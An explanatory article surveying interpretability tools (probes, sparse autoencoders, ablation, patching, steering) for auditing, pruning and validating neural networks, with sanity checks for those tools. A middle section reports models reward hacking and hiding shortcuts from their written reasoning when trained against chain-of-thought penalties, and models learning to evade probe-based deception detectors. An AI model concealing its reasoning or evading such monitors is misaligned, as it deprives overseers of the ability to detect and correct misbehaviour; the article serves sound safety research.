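# Interpretability tools for auditing, pruning and validating trained neural networks

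## Parts of a trained network and the tools that read them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Developers choose the architecture, the training data and the objective, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on that objective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Post-hoc analysis means inspecting or editing a network after training. Auditors use it to look for behaviour that ordinary testing has missed, engineers use it to remove parts of a model, and researchers use it to check claims about how a model works. They all use the same small set of tools, and understanding those tools requires knowing what there is inside a network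 to inspect.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations, which are the numbers the layers compute, differ from one input to the next. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out every weight and activation, but it is difficult to work out what they do.

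Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and modifies that vector layer by layer. It then converts the last vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

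Each transformer layer has two parts. The first consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between tokens. For the token at hand, a head computes a set of shares that add up to one, spread over that token and the ones before it. It then mixes information from those positions in those proportions. The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small network of ordinary neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer $L$ the vector is a running total:

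$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the original token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

The additive form makes a transformer convenient to take apart. One can subtract a single head's contribution from the sum and run the remaining layers on what is left. The result usually differs from the original by more than the subtracted term, because every later layer computes its output from a changed input. A component is any part that one can switch off or edit in this way, from a single weight to a neuron, a head or a whole layer. A circuit is a small set of connected components hypothesized to carry out one behaviour.

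### Post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 300 works and classifies interpretability methods by the part of the network they help to explain (weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations) and by whether they are used during or after training. Intrinsic methods train the model to be easier to study, for example by forcing one layer to represent a list of named concepts. Post-hoc methods are applied to a model that has already been trained.

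Post-hoc methods explain a model after training, so using them to inspect it cannot make it perform worse, though editing it can. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) describe this advantage in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. Critics object that these methods give false explanations, and that there is little reason to expect a true one from a model that wasn't designed to be explained. Madsen and colleagues take this objection seriously, but they also repeat a warning from earlier work that claims of intrinsic, or built-in, interpretability need checking too. They give the example of attention. Studies have reached contradictory conclusions about whether a head's attention weights, which seem to show which words mattered, explain the model's output.

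Pruning, the removal of parts from a network, is hard to classify in this scheme. Räuker and colleagues list it among the intrinsic methods because a network with fewer connections is simpler to analyse, but they list ablation and the search for removable weights as post hoc. Judged by timing alone, cutting weights from a finished model is post-hoc analysis, and a penalty that drives weights to zero during training is a training-time intervention. Some procedures combine the two, such as pruning followed by brief further training to repair the damage.

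### Tools that read

Post-hoc tools that use a model's weights or activations are called white-box tools, while black-box tools need only its inputs and outputs. Several white-box tools record and summarise the computation of the model under study (the target model) without changing it.

Gradient attribution requires the least computation of these methods. For an output $y$ and an internal activation $a$, it computes the derivative $\partial y / \partial a$, the rate at which the output would change for a very small change in the activation. Many versions multiply the derivative by the activation. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every component, which is why the method is popular for large models.

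A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from one layer's activations. To train one, a researcher collects the activations $h$ for many inputs, labels each input with the property (such as whether a sentence is negative), and fits a function such as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ to predict the label. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, a simple function can extract information about the property from the activations.

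The logit lens needs no labels. A transformer converts its last vector into token scores, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to the vectors of earlier layers. When nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2, the middle layers produced sensible but often wrong guesses that later layers refined. Partway through "autoregressive", for instance, the top guess was at first a continuation that would have made "autoreceptor". The method assumes that middle layers encode information the same way as the last layer, which is not true of some models. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a translation for each layer. But the translations are trained to match the model's final output, so Barez and colleagues caution that they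 may hide intermediate steps and show only the computation's final result.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem. One would like to read a layer neuron by neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that activations encode more concepts than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. A feature, in this vocabulary, is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable concept. An SAE is a second, separate network that tries to find such features. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list $z$ of feature strengths, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

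$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero so that a handful of features must account for each activation. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The researcher then names each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. Training an SAE does not change the target model's weights, so the method is still post hoc. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that the learned dictionary is not guaranteed to contain the concept an investigator cares about. Newer tools, the activation oracle and the natural language autoencoder, translate activations into ordinary sentences and are used mainly for auditing.

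### Tools that intervene

The remaining tools change something inside the model while it runs and compare the output with what it would otherwise have been.

Ablation switches off a component, most simply by replacing its activation with zero. Since later layers may never have received a zero from that component during training, researchers often substitute its average over a dataset or its value on another input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each replacement as a point on a scale of how far the component's output has moved. Where zero and average replacement fall on that scale depends on the prompt.

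Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Cirillo and colleagues used it on a transformer that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. The model correctly labelled one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. They then reran it on the rain recording, replacing the output of the first layer's MLP with the output saved from the vacuum cleaner run. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. When they repeated the experiment for each layer, patching any one of the first three MLPs flipped the prediction. Those early layers therefore carry information that can decide the answer. The experiment does not show whether the model would still label the vacuum cleaner recording correctly without one of them.

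Patching every component of a large model separately takes at least one run per component. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch without performing it, by multiplying the gradient at a component by the difference between its activations in the two runs. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole network. The estimate assumes that the network behaves linearly between the two runs.

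A steering vector $v$ is a direction that one adds to an activation, with some strength $\alpha$, to push behaviour one way:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations on prompts that show a behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that do not. For example, subtracting the average for requests that a chatbot answers from the average for requests that it refuses gives a direction associated with refusal. Researchers can use this vector as a kind of probe, by measuring how far an activation points along it, or in an experiment, by adding it to the activation and checking whether the model starts to refuse harmless requests.

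Only an intervention tests a cause directly. A probe may succeed because the activations contain a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer uses, or because the property tends to occur with something else that the model does use. More observations of the same kind can't settle which explanation is right. An intervention holds the input and the weights fixed and changes one quantity, so any difference in the output must come from that change. The two kinds of evidence can disagree in practice. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that some heads with readable attention patterns were dispensable when researchers removed them, while some heads with patterns that were hard to describe were critical.

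Gradients are a borderline case because a derivative describes the effect of a change, but only a vanishingly small one. Räuker and colleagues count gradient attribution among the methods that cannot directly provide causal explanations. If we use the derivative to estimate the effect of removing a component, we have to assume that the slope stays constant over the whole change.

### An example with two redundant parts

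Interventions can also miss a unit's contribution to the output, as a network with two units shows. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a similar example in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to criticise the attribution methods of the time. Let the output be $y = \min(1, a + b)$, where both units have an activation of 2.

| What is removed | $a$ | $b$ | Output |
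|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit $a$ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit $b$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either unit leaves the output at its ceiling of 1, because the other unit is enough to reach it. Removing both reduces the output to 0. Both derivatives are also zero, because the sum is 4 and the output is flat whenever the sum is above 1. An analyst who relied only on single ablations or only on gradients would wrongly conclude that the two units are irrelevant.

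A third unit $c$ with no connection to the output would also have an ablation effect and a gradient of zero, so these scores cannot distinguish it from the two units that matter.

Different methods of recovering the missing information give different answers. Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, compares the activations with a reference state, here $a = b = 0$, and divides the resulting change in output among the units, giving each one half. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from the reference to the actual values, also gives each one half. These are sensible shares of the credit but poor predictions of the effect of removing one unit, which is zero. Patching in the opposite direction gives a third answer. If both units start at zero, restoring $a$ alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so $a$ is sufficient by itself. The gradient estimate of this patch's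 effect is 2, twice the true value, because the slope at zero is 1 and the estimate ignores the ceiling. A single score per unit cannot show that the output needs at least one of the two units but does not depend on which one.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes the general point that tests that change one thing and look for a difference will miss causes that are each sufficient for the same effect. Mueller still rates such tests above correlational methods. How often the problem arises depends on the model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that take both images and text, in cases where the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. Switching off a group of 21 attention heads in Qwen-VL 7B changed the answer on some examples, and on 85.5% of those, switching off any one head left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B the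 figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. In both models, switching off a single head narrowed the favoured answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points even where the answer stayed the same. Measuring scores instead of final answers therefore reveals part of the effect in these models, whereas in the two-unit example the effect is completely hidden.

In the example, unit $b$ does the same thing whether or not $a$ is there, but ablating a component of a transformer changes the input to later components, which may then partly compensate. This effect is known as self-repair. The best-known case involves sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where GPT-2 has to supply "Mary". Some heads contribute little to this until the heads that normally do the job are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measurements of individual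 components in the intact model can fail to distinguish such dormant backups from irrelevant parts. It proposes removing the known primary heads first, then ranking the others by how much their ablation effect has grown. In the small example, once $a$ is gone, removing $b$ eliminates the whole output, while removing $c$ still has no effect. The method recovered the documented backup heads in GPT-2, but it needs a set of primary heads to start from. Without one, the analyst has to search through combinations, and even the smallest GPT-2, with 144 heads, has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

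### Three tasks and their criteria of success

An audit is a search for hidden or unexplained behaviour in a model. It succeeds when it finds a behaviour the auditor did not know about and further tests confirm it. Nobody has a full list of what there is to find in an ordinary model, so researchers also deliberately train a known behaviour, called a planted behaviour, into a test model. They then score auditors on whether they identify it and how often they raise false alarms. An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the same tools have found such behaviours before.

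Pruning removes components from a model, either to make it smaller and faster or to take away something it does. Pruning for size and speed succeeds if it brings a real saving and the loss of performance stays within a limit agreed in advance. In one example from the review of attention-head interventions, researchers removed the least important heads from an older translation model step by step. They discarded 79% of the heads, and translation quality stayed within 0.15 points of the original on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Pruning to remove an unwanted behaviour succeeds if the behaviour disappears and doesn't return, while the model's other abilities remain. Redundancy makes both goals harder to achieve. In the two-unit example, each unit looks safe to delete, and deleting the first does no harm, but deleting the second destroys the output. A pruning score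 computed once, on the intact model, can therefore mislead, and it is safer to measure again after each round of cuts.

Validation tests a claim about how a model works. The claim is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the output. Räuker and colleagues insist that interpretability tools generate "hypotheses - not conclusions", and that an explanation should be believed only if its predictions hold in tests they could have failed. For a circuit, Barez and colleagues give two such predictions: the behaviour should get worse when the circuit is removed, and it should persist when everything outside the circuit is neutralised. They report that few circuits pass both tests and remain small, and that a typical one explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. The two-unit network shows why the tests conflict. Unit $a$ alone passes the second test but fails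 the first, while the pair passes both but is larger than it needs to be to produce the output. A successful validation therefore specifies the intervention, the predicted result and the range of inputs on which the prediction held, since the claim is still a hypothesis outside that range.

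## Deciding whether to analyse the finished model or change its training

A developer who suspects that a model has a hidden fault can inspect and edit the finished network, or change the data, objective or architecture and train again. The first approach, post-hoc analysis, has long been the default, as Gao, Meng and colleagues note in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the alternatives. People who prefer it argue that it needs no retraining, doesn't harm performance and can be done by outsiders, and that the analysis can be repeated and most edits can be undone. They also argue that a tool that played no part in training is more likely to stay informative. Only this last argument bears on whether the findings are correct, since the others concern ease of deployment.

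### No retraining and no loss of performance

Analysing a finished model does not lower its performance, as editing it can, but an analysis tool that runs while the model is in use may still make it less useful. For example, a probe that blocks suspicious answers does not change the weights, but it may also block harmless answers by mistake.

Analysing a finished model doesn't require retraining it, but the analysis tool may need training. A simple probe takes very few resources to fit. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted each probe on 500 of a small model's responses and used another 50 to set the threshold. Labelling the examples can take much more work than fitting the probe. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted probes that would recognise false claims in long answers, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the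 factual claims in answers to questions from a set of about 20,000 and check them by searching the web. Grading a correction with the finished probes then cost about a ninetieth as much as using the original Gemini checker. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but training one requires running the target model on a large body of text to collect activations, and researchers often train a separate one for each layer.

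### Analysis by people who did not train the model

Post-hoc methods also suit institutions that see a model only after it is built. Madsen and colleagues give the example of banking, where regulation already requires quality checks on finished models. They also mention legal proceedings, in which someone may have to explain a decision that has already caused harm. An interpretable design helps in such cases only if the developer chose it years earlier. Madsen and colleagues report that this is rare in industry, because such designs have to be worked out separately for each task. Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) add in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that a company can adapt a good open model cheaply, whereas developing an interpretable one may take too much money and computing.

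How much an outsider can do depends on access. Madsen and colleagues sort post-hoc methods by what they require. Some only run the model on chosen inputs, while others need the training data, the gradients or the complete set of weights and operations. One method for tracing a prediction back to influential training examples needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An outsider who can only send inputs to a company's model and read the replies is limited to black-box tools. Fan and colleagues point out that companies have commercial motives to restrict access, since secrecy protects their work from competitors. Post-hoc analysis is therefore convenient for outsiders mostly when the weights are published or the developer agrees to cooperate.

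White-box tools do not always outperform black-box ones, even with full access to the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, describes the results of direct comparisons between probes and black-box monitors as mixed. Probes matched or beat the monitors at several tasks, including recognising when a model gives a deliberately false answer to a dangerous request. In another study, white-box methods did not measurably help an AI agent audit models for misaligned behaviour.

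### Repeating an analysis and undoing an edit

A finished model is fixed, so two teams can run the same test on it and compare results. Most edits are also easy to reverse. Removing a steering vector immediately restores the original behaviour, and an engineer who has changed the weights can reload a saved copy. A developer can also return to a checkpoint after a failed training run, but can't recover the money spent on it. In practice, an analyst can try hundreds of ablations in the time one retraining takes.

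Analyses of a finished model are easy to repeat, but an analyst who tries hundreds of features, layers and thresholds will find some that seem to explain a behaviour by chance, and has to confirm them on fresh data. Wehner and Fritz, for instance, fitted probes at all the layers of their model and used separate validation data to choose the best one.

Reversibility also has limits. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall them after finding a fault. An edit that the developer can easily undo may also be easy for others to undo, which is a problem if the edit was meant to remove a dangerous ability. Brief retraining often restores knowledge that an edit seemed to have erased.

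### Tools that stay out of training

The remaining argument applies Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI on the output of interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". A later post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes the reasoning that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the tools that analyse how it got there. Otherwise, the reasoning goes, training will teach the model to defeat the tools, and developers will lose sight of misbehaviour where they most need to see it.

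Google produced evidence for this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Solutions with signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, became 26% more common. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grader could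 not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop.

This result concerns written reasoning and may not carry over to activations. A model loses little by leaving a sentence out of its reasoning if it can do the same computation without writing it down. Changing an activation could be harder if later layers depend on it.

Experiments that trained models against probes have had mixed results. Wehner and Fritz used a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, that had not yet been trained to behave well. For each of 10,000 prompts, they generated five responses and trained the model to prefer the least toxic to the most toxic. In one version of the experiment, an ordinary text classifier scored toxicity. In the others, one probe or ten probes scored it from the model's activations. They then fitted new probes to the trained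 models to see whether toxicity was still detectable. The last column below gives the probability that a new probe ranks a random toxic response above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Judge used in training | Toxic responses afterwards | Accuracy of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

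Before training, 23% of responses were toxic, so all three judges helped. The probes stayed informative after models had trained against them, and deteriorated most in the model trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell responses apart by their probe scores favours keeping the information that the probes use. They ran each version only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three responses. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, unlike deception, which worries critics most.

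*The Obfuscation Atlas* studied deception using reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, on coding tasks where a model could score well by writing the expected test answers into its program. A probe-based detector lowered the reward when it flagged deception. Some models stayed honest, while others became deceptive in ways that the detector missed. Training reliably produced honest models when the detector's penalty was large enough and a second penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. The detector could also stop working because the model's activations drifted during reinforcement learning, with or without the detector's penalty. Wehner and Fritz cite two other experiments from 2025. In one, training with lie detectors led to honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. In the other, models learned to evade simple linear probes but not more elaborate ones.

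Critics reply that these runs were short. A longer run gives a model more chances to find dishonest answers that the detector misses, and reinforcement learning will strengthen those answers whenever they earn a reward. This is a serious objection to relying on one detector throughout a large training run, and the published experiments do not resolve it. They do suggest that ordinary training can make a probe less reliable even when nobody trains against it, so an auditor should refit or at least recheck the probe on the finished model.

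### When a tool is worth spending on training

Defenders of training on internals point out that all training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, including training on outputs. On this view, what matters is how such training changes two quantities: how many models have the fault, and how often the tool misses it. Suppose that a share $p$ of candidate models have a hidden fault, that the tool misses a share $m$ of the faulty ones, and that it never raises a false alarm. The probability that a model which passes the test is faulty is then

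$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $p$ and $m$ are both 0.2. If the developer uses the tool only as a final test, 4.8% of the models that pass are faulty. If the developer trains against the tool, and this raises $m$ to 0.9 without making faults rarer, the figure rises to 18%, hardly better than the 20% with no test. But if the same training also cuts $p$ to 0.02, the figure is 1.8%, which is better than using the tool only as a final test.

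The developer can't easily tell which of these has happened, because 98% of models pass in the bad case and 99.8% in the good one. Telling them apart takes a second tool that was not used in training and does not miss the same problems as the one that was. It therefore seems reasonable to train on some internal signals as long as the developer holds others back for testing, but reckless to train on all of them.

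Keeping a tool in reserve takes discipline. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made the same kind of mistake as Google more than once ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Repeated audits can also cause problems if the developer adjusts the training after each failure, since the adjustments that survive may help a model pass without fixing it. Discarding every model that fails and training a fresh one does no damage in the example above, because the share of faulty models among those that pass stays at 4.8% if the attempts are independent.

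### Approximate explanations and late repairs

A post-hoc explanation can leave out most of a network and still be right about whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode. Fan and colleagues argue that such an explanation can never be completely faithful, because one that matched the network in every respect would be the network. They also point out a more troubling problem, that users often don't know where an explanation departs from the model. Gao and colleagues accept that interventions such as ablation are more faithful than methods that only approximate the model, but note that these interventions produce many small, local findings that are difficult to assemble into an account of the whole.

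By the time an auditor examines a finished model, the developer has already paid for training, and the best repair may be more training. This is especially likely when the audit traces a behaviour to faulty training data. The interpretability company Goodfire studied such a case in OLMo 2, a family of open language models that picked up a harmful behaviour during preference training, the stage in which a model learns to favour some responses over others. Its researchers ranked the training examples by their likely contribution to the behaviour. They then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped which response in each pair counted as better, and repeated the stage. They didn't have to start from scratch because the OLMo release includes the checkpoint from just before preference training. The researchers analysed the model after training but repaired it by changing the training, which required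 the data and the checkpoint as well as the weights.

### What training-time changes can offer

Gao and colleagues count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, one network converts the input into scores for named concepts, and a second network makes its prediction from those scores alone, so the prediction must depend on the concepts. The second network can't use any information that the concepts leave out, which can reduce accuracy. Some versions recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel for unnamed information, but then part of the explanation may be in the side channel. Gao and colleagues believe that interpretable designs can now compete with ordinary ones at scale, but their survey also includes reasons for caution. One design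 that replaces fixed neuron functions with learned curves becomes slow and inaccurate as it grows, and the evidence for another, which builds activations from a learned codebook, comes from fairly small language models.

Sparse post-training changes an existing model instead of designing a new one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every attention connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed. They then trained the model further to solve

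$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the model's error in predicting the next token, and $\tau$ is the largest error they would accept. The training closes as many gates as it can without exceeding that limit. In OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion weights, only 0.44% of the connections stayed open, and in a small GPT-2 only 0.22%, which is less than one per token on average. The resulting circuits needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

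Draye and colleagues say this preserves performance, and the drop is small. They allowed the error to rise from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo-7B, which raises perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each token, by about 4%. For an auditor, a bigger limitation is that the sparse network is a new model. A circuit found in it explains the original only if the two work the same way, and they could have similar scores without doing so. The method is most useful to a developer who is willing to deploy the sparse version.

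Other proposals change what a model learns from its data. In steering during fine-tuning, the developer adds a steering vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains on new examples, then removes the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the examples should put less pressure on the weights to learn it. Goodfire argues more broadly for "intentional design", which means using interpretability tools to predict what a model will learn from each example and then intervening to change that. The company concedes that working against a fixed target such as an SAE feature will eventually fail, because the model will find another way to express the concept.

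Prasad and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, directly compare the two approaches. Their probes flagged claims that were probably false in Gemma-3-12B-IT's answers, and the model then had to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the results, and reinforcement learning rewarded good retractions and corrections. They computed the scores from a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text, to stop the model in training from earning rewards by shifting its own activations. The probes still worked well enough on the trained model to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections.

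With the probes running alongside it, the trained model made 58% fewer false claims than the original model did on its own. The original model made roughly 31% fewer, without any retraining, when it had the same monitoring and corrections were inserted into its answers as it wrote. When Prasad and colleagues broke down the 58%, only 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserted corrections making later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. In this experiment, monitoring the original model reduced false claims more than training alone did, and combining the two reduced them most. The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because it rewarded the model for handling flagged claims well, and the improvement in unflagged writing was a by-product.

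## Checking the interpretability tool before relying on it

Interpretability tools can produce convincing explanations of structure that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper describes similar results from attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, which have given plausible explanations of networks with random weights that have learned nothing. Published failures suggest five checks to make before using a tool in an audit: randomise the network, retrain the tool, give it a meaningless task, compare it with a method that needs less compute, and look for rival explanations.

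### Randomise the weights

The best-known version of this check concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. A map that only traces the edges of objects can look sensible even when it is unrelated to the classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced a model's trained weights with random ones and computed the map again. The weights hold what the model learned from its data, so an explanation of the model should change when they change. For example, the gradient explanation of $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. In deep networks, they randomised the layers both cumulatively and one at a time, and compared each new map with the original. A second test compares the map with one from a model trained on shuffled labels.

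Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Later methods, including those in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), have passed the test of whether their maps depend on the weights.

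The result also depends on the test images. In a picture of one object, a correct map and a simple outline of the object may highlight much the same pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, gave a visibly different map for a random network, and so passed the check. If a method fails on ordinary photographs, its maps are therefore poor evidence about the model on those photographs, but the method may still work on images where right and wrong explanations look different.

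Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other passages also activated the feature. In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Features scored near chance when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word's vector, so lenient scoring alone does not explain the result.

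Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since each concept appears rarely, and that a random network largely preserves this sparsity. Features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while features from the later layers of trained models were less tied to single words. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. It also doesn't show that the trained model's features are artefacts, because an SAE may accurately describe a random network that just passes on the current word. An analyst can run the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the target model and count only the difference as evidence of learning.

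Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the tool instead of the model. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts fixed at random values. In their main comparison, each feature's direction could move only slightly from its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on the quality of their descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The causal editing test measures whether changing features can make a model place Paris in Japan without altering its other outputs about the city.

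The restriction still left a lot of room for learning, because a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. With completely frozen directions, the share of variance that one type of SAE explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and causal editing scores for another fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, so both measures detect some learning. Accuracy at recognising a concept from a single feature was 0.70 for both frozen and ordinary SAEs in one comparison, which suggests that it does not detect learning. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

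They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features. This is a problem for auditors because a feature linked to a hidden behaviour may be active on very little ordinary text.

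### Retrain the tool with another seed

An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If its features were the model's own units of computation, a second SAE with a different seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

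Many features found in only one of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other SAE was unrelated. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this study used a different model, smaller dictionaries and a looser matching rule. About 52% of features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of the runs), while 10% were unstable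 (recurring in at most 5%).

The unstable features mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often, and still damaged the predictions much less. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Few of these features recurred individually, but together they covered nearly the same region of activation space in each run. A feature that fails the seed check is therefore not a natural unit of the model, but it may still describe part of a real structure.

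The type of SAE makes a large difference. The standard ReLU version below uses a sparsity penalty, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

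The TopK design, which did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, is the least stable of the three, so no design does best on every check. Longer training reduced the unstable share of TopK features only to about 8%. It was more effective to pool the features from several SAEs, keep the ones most likely to recur, and train the resulting SAE briefly. That SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and stayed competitive on a standard benchmark, although building it requires several training runs.

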